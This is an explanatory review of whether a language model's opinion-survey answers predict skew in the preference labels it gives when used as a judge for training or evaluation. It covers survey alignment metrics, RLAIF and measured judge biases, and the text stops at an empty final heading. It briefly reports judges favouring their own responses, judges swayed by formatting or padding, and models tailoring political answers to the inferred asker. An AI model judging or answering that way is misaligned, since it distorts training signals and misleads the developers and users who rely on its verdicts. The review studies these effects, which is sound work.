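# Do a language model's survey answers predict bias in the preference labels it produces?

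## What are opinion skew and AI preference labels?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. In recent years, researchers have given these models multiple-choice questions from opinion polls and compared their answers with people's. The models' answers are closer to those of some demographic groups or countries than to those of others, and opinion skew is the size of that difference.

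Developers also use language models as judges. A judge reads two responses to the same prompt and decides which is better. Its verdict, which may be a choice or a probability, is an AI preference label. Developers use these labels in place of human ratings to train other models, and also to score finished models. If a model's survey answers are closer to those of American liberals than to those of American conservatives, it is reasonable to suspect that the same model, as a judge, is biased against responses that conservatives would prefer. But this is an inference from how the model answers surveys to how it compares responses, which is a different task.

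### Reading opinions from answer letters

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out the method that most later work follows. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls in the American Trends Panel, a US survey series run by the Pew Research Center. Pew records respondents' demographics, so each question comes with one distribution of answers for the American public and one for each of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65.

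The researchers give the model the question with its options lettered A, B, C and so on, in Pew's order. They record only the log probability of each letter as the next token, rather than having the model write an answer. They then exclude the "refused" option, exponentiate the remaining log probabilities and rescale the results to sum to one. This gives a distribution over the options that they can compare with the poll's percentages.

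Comparing the two distributions takes some care, because survey options usually have an order. Suppose that everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model with all its probability on "a fair amount" is nearly right, and a model with all of it on "not at all" is as wrong as it can be, yet many standard measures would give both the same score. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other when moving probability across one option costs one unit. Their alignment score between a model $m$ and a group $G$ is

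$$A(m,G)=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\left(1-\frac{W\big(D_m(q),D_G(q)\big)}{N-1}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions, $D_m(q)$ and $D_G(q)$ are the two answer distributions, $W$ is the distance between them and $N$ is the number of options. Since $N-1$ is the largest distance possible, the score runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means a perfect match.

In an invented example, a model answers a question with four ordered options, giving them probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The shares choosing each option are 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 in group G, and 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 in group H. For ordered options, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals. The first three running totals are 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 for the model and 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90 for group G, so the gaps are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and the distance is 0.40. Dividing by 3 gives 0.13, and subtracting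 that from 1 gives an alignment of 0.87. For group H, the gaps are 0.50, 0.55 and 0.35, so the distance is 1.40 and the alignment is 0.53. The model's opinion skew towards G over H on this question is the difference between the two alignments, 0.33.

Real differences are much smaller than that because they are averages over about 1,500 questions, and the groups do not disagree very sharply on most of them.

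### Which groups and countries the answers resembled

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Some were base models, which had learned only to continue text from the internet. The developers had further trained others on human feedback, in which people rate or write responses and the model learns to produce the kind they approve of. The scores below are for two OpenAI models, davinci (base) and text-davinci-003 (tuned with human feedback).

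| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The tuned model, text-davinci-003, scored lower than davinci for every group, including liberals, because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no group of people is that unanimous. It was further from liberals than davinci was, though closer to them than to conservatives, so saying that human feedback moved it towards liberals is imprecise. Opinion skew is the gap between the scores for those two groups, whatever their level. The gap was 0.001 for davinci and 0.038 for text-davinci-003.

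The developers published incomplete descriptions of their models, so differences between the base and tuned models may not come from tuning alone. The results also varied by developer. AI21's tuned model, like its base models, was closest in opinion to moderates and people on low incomes, while OpenAI's tuned models were closest to people who were liberal, well educated, well off and not religious. No model closely matched the opinions of people over 65, widowed people or frequent churchgoers. The skew also varied by topic, and on religion even text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's tuned models, was closer to conservatives.

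For countries the counterpart is GlobalOpinionQA. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled 2,556 questions, of which 2,203 came from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, an academic survey of beliefs and values in many countries. They put these to one model from Anthropic, the company where they worked. Again they recorded the model's probabilities over the options and compared them with each country's average answers, but they used a different measure of closeness, one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. *CultureBank* (2024), which reuses the dataset, writes the distance out as

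$$JSD(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

where $KL(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_i P_i\log_2(P_i/M_i)$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly $M$ serves as a stand-in for $P$. With logarithms to base 2 the distance lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap), and it is the same in both directions. In the invented example above, the similarity comes to 0.81 for group G and 0.46 for group H, the same ranking as before. But this measure pays no attention to the order of the options. The model that answers "a fair amount" to a unanimous "a great deal" scores 0, exactly like the one that answers "not at all".

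The Anthropic model's answers came closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but could still differ widely from theirs. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of people in the United States choose it, as do 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of human-feedback training and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This seems to conflict with the result for OpenAI's models, but both findings may be right, since they concern different companies' models and different comparisons (countries in one case, mainly American social groups in the other).

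In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) used written answers instead of letter probabilities. They asked five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, ten questions under ten wordings of the instruction (only one for GPT-3). The questions are the ones used to build the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as tolerance and gender equality. The other runs from traditional to secular values. All five models were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the map. GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The models differed more on the traditional-secular axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo was markedly more secular than GPT-3. Tao and colleagues suggest that human feedback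 may have contributed to the shift, but OpenAI had disclosed too little about its training for them to test this.

These results come from models that their makers have long since replaced, but newer models show the same American pattern. In April 2026, Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,540 Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, for *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). They took one written answer per question. Each model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divide the parties most. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) used the original procedure, which relies on the probabilities a model gives to each answer letter. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. That gap of 0.047 is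 about the size of the liberal-conservative gap for text-davinci-003, though the groups are not the same. It is unclear how far any of these figures can be trusted, because the lean reversed in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment when the prompt presented the asker as a conservative Republican.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the OpinionQA formula to countries, using 144 World Values Survey questions. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 for the United States, 0.895 for Chile, 0.817 for China, 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average over all countries, 0.862, and also scored high for the United States and low for Egypt. However, the prompt told the models to estimate how humans may respond rather than give their own answers. A country whose people answer much like the world average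 will also score high with almost any model. The paper allowed for this by measuring how close the average human distribution comes to each country. Relative to that baseline, DeepSeek-R1 was about as close to the United States as expected, but too far from most other countries, especially developing ones.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the cultural-map study on twelve models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two models declined to answer so many questions that they could not be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from Chinese developers, all fell in the self-expression half. Their positions on that axis still varied widely, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28 and GPT-4o-mini at 6.05. Changing the tone of the prompt could move a single model by as much as 2.4 units.

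Models show similar leanings outside surveys. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and found that most supported social media posts by Democratic politicians more than posts by Republicans. This task is closer to preference labeling than a survey is, because the model responds to text that someone else wrote, but it measures the model's agreement with the text rather than its judgment of the text's quality. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini gave on personal dilemmas for people in ten countries. On average, the advice was more individualist than the countries' World Values Survey answers would suggest. The gap was largest for Nigeria, while for Japan the advice was less individualist than the survey answers would suggest.

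### How a judge produces a label

The usual way to train a chatbot on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of responses, and a reward model learns from their choices to score any response. The chatbot then learns by trial and error to write responses that score well. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI judge chooses between the responses instead of people.

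The first large demonstration was *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. To illustrate the procedure with an invented example, suppose a parent writes that their sixteen-year-old refuses to come to church any more, and asks how to make him go. This is milder than most of the 182,831 prompts that Anthropic used at this stage, which were attempts to draw out harmful answers. The model in training writes two responses. Response A advises the parent to let the boy decide. Response B says that a family may reasonably expect its children to attend, and suggests how to raise the matter without a fight.

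The judge, which Bai and colleagues call the feedback model, now receives the conversation, a principle, and the two responses as options (A) and (B). A principle is a written instruction that sets the standard for comparing the responses. The researchers had written sixteen, together called a constitution, and drew one at random for each comparison. Under one principle, the judge is to choose the less harmful response, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The input ends with the words "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probabilities the judge gives to the two letters, as in OpinionQA. If the judge gives 0.56 to (A) and 0.24 to (B), with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling them to sum to 1 yields the label, which is 0.70 for (A) and 0.30 for (B).

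Nobody has asked the judge for its opinion of compulsory churchgoing, and the principle does not settle what a wise and ethical person would tell the parent. If opinion skew enters the labels at all, one would look for it in comparisons like this one.

The label then becomes a training target. The reward model gives each response a score, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and the difference between them implies a probability that A is better:

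$$P(A \text{ better})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores until this probability approaches the label. For a label of 0.70, the difference between the scores has to be about 0.85. A single label has little effect, but if the judge slightly favors responses like the one that lets him decide across thousands of comparisons, the reward model can learn this pattern and pass it on to the chatbot.

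Three details of Anthropic's set-up are relevant to this question. First, the AI labels covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reward model trained on 135,296 human comparisons, so the judge's leanings were one influence among several. Second, the labels were soft. Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. A judge can therefore influence the training without changing which response it rates higher, by giving 0.75 where another judge would give 0.65, and a researcher who records only the choices will miss this. Third, the judge was usually a base model with no human-feedback tuning, though the researchers used a tuned model when they had the judge reason in writing before choosing. The judge's own opinion skew is what matters for the labels, and base models in Santurkar and colleagues' data showed little of the liberal lean that chatbots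 are known for.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) changed the method in several ways. Their judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, read two candidate responses and gave probabilities for the tokens "1" and "2". Judges tend to favor a response because of where it appears, which is called position bias, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A response that gets 0.70 when shown first and 0.56 when shown second ends up with 0.63. They trained the reward model on these averages. In a second variant, they dropped the reward model and had the judge rate each response from 1 to 10 during training. The rating is the average of the ten numbers, weighted by the probability of each, so a judge that puts 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8 gives 7.1. The researchers then rescaled the ratings to lie between −1 and 1.

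Human evaluators preferred the RLAIF model's summaries to those of a model without such training 71% of the time. The figure for a model trained on human labels was 73%, a difference too small to be meaningful. The RLAIF model did better on harmlessness, with 88% of its responses rated harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels. Lee and colleagues also estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels, which partly explains the interest in them.

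They checked the labels themselves by counting how often the judge's choice matched a human annotator's. This method treats the annotator's preference as representative of people in general, so a judge could score well and still agree much more often with some kinds of people than with others.

A recent statistical overview, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes both routes, in which AI labels train either a reward model or the chatbot itself. It describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a human prefers one response with an AI proxy, and bias in the judge can distort the training objective. It also describes a method that uses no preferences and rewards a model for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer in mathematics. No program can check an answer to the parent's question about church. Where people disagree about values, a developer still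 has to get a training signal from someone's preferences or from a judge.

### Carry-over

In both measurements, a researcher shows a model some lettered options and reads the probabilities of the letters. The options are positions on an issue in the survey and two pieces of writing in the comparison. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether alignment measured by multiple choice would also appear when people put these models to use. Tao and colleagues warned against assuming that it would. They noted that people's answers to values surveys correlate with their behavior, but that we can't take this for granted with a language model.

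To state the question precisely, we need a measure of skew in labels that matches the one for surveys. Label skew is the degree to which a judge's verdicts agree more with the preferences of some groups or countries than with those of others. To measure it, one can use response pairs on which members of two groups have stated their own preferences, and count how often the judge chooses the response that most of each group prefers. If the judge agrees with liberals on 68% of the pairs and with conservatives on 61%, its label skew towards liberals is 7 percentage points. If the labels are probabilities, one can compare them with the share of each group that prefers the first response, which also detects skew too small to change which response the judge chooses.

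Carry-over is the extent to which a model's opinion skew appears as label skew when the same model acts as judge. Write $O_m$ for the opinion skew of model $m$ towards G over H, and $L_m$ for its label skew towards G over H. In the simplest form the claim is that, across models,

$$L_m=a+b\,O_m+\text{noise}$$

with $b$ above zero. The constant $a$ stands for any tilt that all the judges share whatever their survey answers, for instance because responses that please group G happen to be longer or more polite. The slope $b$ is the carry-over. The two skews come in different units, hundredths of an alignment score and percentage points of agreement, so nobody should expect them to be equal. What carry-over requires is that a survey predict the direction and the size of the label skew, so that a model with more of the one has more of the other. This is a claim about prediction, and it would leave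 open whether the opinion causes the label or both come from some third thing in the training.

Predicting label skew also takes more than getting its direction right. Suppose one model has an opinion skew of 0.05 towards liberals and another of 0.01, and as judges both show a label skew of 7 points in the same direction. The survey answers match the direction of the label skew both times, but guessing "liberal" for every model without running a survey would have done just as well.

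## Why might a model answer one way and judge another?

An opinion poll might ask the parent's question about church as "Should parents make teenagers attend religious services?", with the options "yes" and "no", which differ only in the position they state. The two replies that a judge compares also differ in practicality, length and tone. A model could give "no" a probability of 90% in the poll and still, as judge, choose the reply that says yes because it gives the parent something useful to do.

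### How the two tasks differ

A principle that asks for the wiser reply makes the judge rely on whatever it learned about wisdom in training, while a detailed rubric leaves less room for this. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) had three judges score role-play responses on ten political traits. They chose Grok-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because their own trials had placed these models on the right, on the left and near the center, respectively. The judges still agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In *Poli-Bias* (2026), Claude compared responses about international conflicts on five dimensions and had to support its scores with quotations. Hiding which countries were involved changed the scores only slightly.

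These results suggest that a judge's opinions matter little when the rubric is specific. But both tasks were to describe what a text says, and choosing the better text may leave more room for the judge's opinions. Agreement between judges cannot rule out a lean that they all share. Khetan and Khetan's judges gave a deliberately balanced text an average score of 15.5 on a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Either the text was less balanced than intended or all three judges place the center too far to the right. Other researchers simply assume that a model's opinions affect its labels. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) used judges from China, the EU and the US on the grounds that "a model's own leanings are inseparable from its labels".

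Most comparisons involve no stance. Pollsters choose questions because people disagree about them, while preference data is full of practical requests. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. Two models both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it. Their replies differed in presentation and optional tips, so no opinion about politics or religion could help a judge choose between them.

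Responses that differ in stance usually differ in other ways too, such as how much they hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases of confidence or doubt to responses and found that judges preferred neutral wording to confident wording, and both to hedged wording. The effect was smaller in more capable judges. In one of the job interview examples in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a candidate asked about feedback from teammates began "I try to take it constructively", and Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer a score of 1 for lack of detail. The answer was only a sentence long, so the criticism had some basis, but the paper suggests that the tentative phrasing lowered the score.

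This matters for label skew because responses on one side of an issue may be hedged more than those on the other. If responses that support compulsory churchgoing tend to have more caveats, a judge that penalizes caveats will favor the other side, even if its choices don't depend on the stance on churchgoing itself. Refusals cause a similar problem. Santurkar and colleagues could drop the "refused" option from their survey data, but a judge may have to compare a refusal with an answer. Under a harmlessness principle, it may choose the refusal regardless of the answer's stance.

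A two-option poll also forces a model to pick a side, while a judge may see a response that presents both sides. If the judge prefers the balanced response to the strict one and to the permissive one by the same amount, its labels on those pairs favor neither side, however lopsided its poll answers are. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more, and also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. So a model that gives "no" a 90% probability when it has to choose may give most of its probability to "it depends" when that option is available.

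Training can also change how a model does one task without changing how it does the other. Developers may train a chatbot to avoid taking sides when users ask for its opinion. This training affects the replies the model writes, but it's unclear whether it also changes how the model compares two replies by other writers. A model that declines many survey questions, as two of Nguyen and Ahmad's models did, can still produce preference labels, and those labels may be skewed. Conversely, a developer could train a model to judge replies even-handedly without changing its survey answers.

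### An illustration with numbers

A simple model shows how much room these differences leave for stance. Statisticians have long used models of this kind for paired comparisons, and, as *DIAL* (2026) notes, some include a term for the order in which the options appear. The weights below are invented. The log-odds of an outcome are the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, so 50% is 0, 60% is about 0.4 and 90% is about 2.2. For a judge comparing responses A and B, let

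$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=w_q\,\Delta q+w_s\,\Delta s+w_v\,\Delta v+p$$

where $\Delta q$ is how much better A is in quality, $\Delta s$ is the difference in style, and $\Delta v$ is the difference in stance. The last is 1 if A takes the side that the model favors in surveys and B takes the other, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if the two don't differ in stance. Each $w$ is the weight that the judge gives to that difference. The position term $p$ is positive if the judge favors whichever response comes first, here A.

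A model that picks one survey option 90% of the time has log-odds of 2.2 for it. The survey options differ only in stance, order and wording. Suppose the same model has a stance weight of 0.4 as a judge. If two responses differ only in stance and the position term is zero, it prefers the response on its own side 60% of the time. If that response is worse in quality, the model prefers it with the following probabilities.

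| How much worse the congenial response is, in log-odds | Chosen with no stance weight | Chosen with a stance weight of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 25% |
| 3.0 | 5% | 7% |

In the second row, for example, the log-odds are 0.4 − 1.5 = −1.1, so the judge picks the congenial response 25% of the time, which is more often than it would without the stance weight. As the quality gap grows, stance shifts this probability by fewer percentage points, because quality alone makes the verdict nearly certain.

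Suppose that 5% of the pairs in a dataset differ in stance and are otherwise equal. If the judge is ten percentage points more likely to choose the congenial response on those pairs, and stance has no effect on the rest, the average shift across the dataset is half a percentage point. A developer who checks only how often the judge agrees with people overall would probably not notice it. But a chatbot trained on these labels learns how to answer contested questions largely from that 5%. In a dataset of 180,000 comparisons, about the number of harmlessness prompts Anthropic had, that 5% is 9,000 pairs, and the judge would choose the congenial response in about 900 more of them than a neutral judge would.

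Those figures treat the label as a probability, or as a random choice made with that probability. If the developer instead records whichever response gets more than 50%, a stance weight of 0.4 decides the label for every pair in which the other terms sum to between −0.4 and 0.4, and has no effect on the others. On matched pairs, the judge would choose the congenial response every time. The same stance weight can therefore look negligible or overwhelming, depending on how close the pairs are and how the developer records the verdicts.

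There is also a difficulty in measuring the stance weight at all. Imagine one judge with a stance weight of 0.4, and a second with no stance weight that rates every congenial response 0.4 higher in quality. They produce exactly the same labels. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove the general version of this. If $\theta_i$ is the quality of response $i$, $x_i$ is any fixed feature of it and $c$ is the judge's weight on the feature, then for any number $\delta$ the substitution

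$$\theta_i'=\theta_i+\delta x_i,\qquad c'=c-\delta$$

leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. More data does not help. Xu and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 26-fold, and in all 48 sets of verdicts the comparisons still carried no information about how to divide the judge's preference between quality and feature.

One study of elaborate wording showed the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so quality cancels out of the comparison. The equivalent for opinions is a stance-matched pair, but changing a response's stance without changing its content is harder than adding a few words.

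Correcting for a feature helps only if the feature is unrelated to quality. When Xu and colleagues corrected GPT-4o-mini's verdicts for length and formatting on a set of pairs where the worse response was designed to look attractive, agreement with people rose from 58% to 86%. On a set of news summaries, where people did prefer longer ones, correcting for length made the ranking worse. The same applies to stance, because some disputed claims are false and a judge should prefer responses that reject them. But there is no agreed standard of quality for advice on whether to make a teenager go to church, so groups may disagree about whether a judge's preference is bias.

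### How strong are the other influences?

Researchers have measured many biases in model judges, and a preference about stance would have to compete with these. They usually change something that ought not to matter and see whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests for twelve biases this way, for instance by lengthening an answer, inserting an invented citation, or telling the judge that 90% of people prefer one response. None of the twelve concerns the position a response takes on a contested question.

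In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared five judges on pairs of responses that should have been judged ties. The score is the share of verdicts for one kind of response minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias. Formatting had the largest effect. When the content was the same and only one response used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 in favor of markdown, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. If Gemini never declared a tie, 0.76 would mean that it chose markdown 88% of the time. The log-odds would be 2.0, five times the invented stance weight above. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time on average, so readability does not seem to explain the judges' preference. Length had weaker effects, ranging from 0.44 in favor of longer responses for Llama to 0.12 in favor of shorter ones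 for Claude.

Xu and colleagues estimated similar effects, as log-odds, for fifteen judges. They built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, and elaborated some answers with clauses that sounded authoritative but added no content. The table shows the elaboration weight and the position term for six of the judges. The percentages are the chances that a judge chooses the elaborate answer, or the first one, when nothing else differs.

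| Judge | Elaboration | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.78 (86%) | +0.35 (59%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | +1.00 (73%) | −2.40 (8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.46 (61%) | +1.42 (81%) |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.14 (53%) | +0.95 (72%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 (51%) | +1.36 (80%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 (38%) | +0.05 (51%) |

The elaboration figures assume that elaboration and quality are unrelated, which the researchers ensured here. Claude Opus 4.8 judged only one set of 30 answers. Even so, padding seems to sway the stronger judges much less than the weaker ones, and the stronger judges picked out the fully correct answers without error. This does not necessarily make them neutral on contested topics. If style counts for less and neither response contains factual errors, there is less to outweigh a preference about stance.

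The position terms are large even for strong judges. Soumik found a position bias of at most 0.04, but in a test where the judges saw two identical responses and could declare a tie. Position probably matters more when a judge has to choose between different responses of similar quality. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, allowed no ties. When they swapped the order of the responses, GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 58.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, and 50.7% on the more technical Arena-Hard.

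Running each pair in both orders corrects for most of this. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the position term and changes nothing else. In the notation above, half the sum of the two log-odds for response A is therefore the combined effect of quality, style and stance, and half their difference is the position term. With only one order, the position term cannot be separated from the other effects.

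Averaging the probabilities from both response orders, as Lee and colleagues did, can make a preference about stance look smaller than it is when position bias is strong. With a stance weight of 0.4 and the position term of 1.42 in the table for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge chooses the congenial response 86% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 56%, but a judge with the same stance weight and no position bias would choose it 60% of the time. Averaging the log-odds, 1.82 and −1.02, gives back the original 0.4.

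Scoring responses one at a time doesn't eliminate order bias. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a judge that rates a text against a rubric is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and the order of the rubric's options influenced all six judges in the study. Option order can also influence survey answers, so some of what the two tasks share may be a tendency to pick particular letters or numbers.

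Studies disagree about how serious judges' biases are in general. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested twelve kinds and found that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, remained highly susceptible to several. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the best judges usually gave biased texts lower scores than clean ones. Its judges rated one text at a time, which may partly explain the difference. People have many of the same weaknesses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites studies in which human raters preferred responses that agreed with the user and judged assertive responses to be more factual than they were. A judge that matches human raters may therefore still have these biases.

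### Why some carry-over is likely

A model uses the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, to produce both the survey answer and the verdict. Whatever made "no" the likelier answer about compulsory churchgoing is still in the model when it compares two replies to the parent. It would not affect the verdict if that part of the model played no role in judging, or if something else cancelled its effect. Either is possible, but neither should be the default assumption.

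A more specific reason is that judges tend to favor text that they find predictable. Researchers measure this by perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

and it is low when the model gave each token a high probability. As *Play Favorites* (2025) recounts, Stureborg and colleagues found in 2024 that judges gave higher scores to texts with lower perplexity, which some researchers call familiarity bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes later work by Wataoka and colleagues suggesting that judges' preference for their own writing may be a case of this wider preference for familiar text.

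If a model would usually advise letting the boy decide, a reply giving that advice should be more predictable to it than one that insists on church, and may score higher for that reason. But the effect could be small. Suppose the model would take the permissive side 90% of the time, and that once a reply has committed to either side, its remaining words are equally predictable. The log probabilities of the two replies then differ by 2.2 in total, or 0.011 per token over 200 tokens, which makes the strict reply's perplexity about 1% higher. Ordinary differences in wording could easily outweigh this. The gap would be larger if the strict side's arguments and vocabulary were also less predictable to the model throughout, which is plausible for views that are rare in its training data.

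Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own responses, would also bias labels toward the stances the model favors, because its responses presumably tend to take those stances. The size of this effect varies widely between models. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the score each judge gave its own responses on Arena-Hard with the average score from the other judges. GLM-4-flash rated itself 90% above that average, while GPT-4o rated itself 38% below it. This measure is imperfect because a judge that disagrees with the others may be right.

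Yang and colleagues tried to separate self-preference from quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the responses of 20 models, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. They then counted how often each model chose its own response, and subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs without its own responses. More capable models were not less biased, and some were more biased. Having the judge compare the responses on one dimension at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method still relies on two models' scores to identify equally good responses, so any preference those two models share counts as quality.

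Self-preference may matter less in RLAIF than in rankings of chatbots. In Anthropic's procedure, both responses come from the model in training, so the judge can't favor its own developer's model over another's. It can still favor the response more like what it would have written, and on a contested question that may be the one whose stance is closer to its own.

### Do models judge as they write and choose?

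If models were consistent across tasks in general, that would make carry-over more likely. Liu, Liu and Cohan tested one kind of consistency, using 15 models and taking GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. They ranked the models by how often GPT-4o preferred their responses to those of an older GPT-4, and then by how well their verdicts as judges matched GPT-4o's. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.84 on AlpacaEval and 0.97 on Arena-Hard. (Spearman's measure is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.)

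This is strong evidence that models that write well also judge well, at least as measured by GPT-4o, but it says little about opinions. Two models with opposite politics could both rank near the top in writing and judging. The researchers also discarded every comparison in which GPT-4o's verdict changed with the order of the responses, and without this step the correlation fell considerably. The discarded comparisons are the close calls, where a preference about stance would be most likely to decide the verdict.

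The result also concerns rankings of models, and a single model can be inconsistent even when the rankings agree. *RankAlign* (2025) discusses the generator-validator gap, in which a model gives an answer and then rejects it when asked whether it is correct. If this happens with questions of fact, we can hardly assume that a model will endorse its own survey answers when it judges someone else's reply that contains them.

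Research on values comes closer to the question. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) ranked 16 values in two ways for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first by asking the models to choose between pairs of values in the abstract, then by what they chose to do in concrete dilemmas. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th in the abstract but first in at least some of the results from the dilemmas. With only 16 values, correlations of this size are consistent with no relationship, so they don't show that the models did the opposite of what they said. But they also don't support the idea that stated values predict choices.

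Mahajan and colleagues repeated the exercise with more models and found that the result depends on whether models can give neutral answers. When models had to choose a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two varied widely across models and was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally, and the researchers excluded those neutral answers when ranking the values, Llama's correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also answer the dilemmas neutrally, many of their correlations fell to around zero or below, because so few non-neutral choices were left for ranking the values.

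Preference labeling resembles the second of these set-ups because a judge generally has to favor one response, though choosing an action in a dilemma is still not the same as judging a text. If the pattern holds for judges, survey answers will predict labels best on questions where a model takes a side even though it could have stayed neutral. Instructing a model with its own stated values may not be enough to make its choices match them. When Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its stated ranking of values before the dilemmas, the choices of many models, including all those in the Claude family, matched the ranking less well than they had without it.

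## Are survey answers stable enough to predict anything else?

A survey score can predict a model's labels only if it reflects something steady about the model. If the score changes when a researcher lists the options in reverse, part of it comes from the order. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that recurs when someone repeats it, and the rest is noise. Noise makes relationships look weaker than they are. Suppose opinion skew and label skew have a true correlation of 0.8 across models, but half of the variation in the survey scores is noise. Even with perfectly measured labels, a researcher would see a correlation of only about 0.57.

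### Answer order and flat answers

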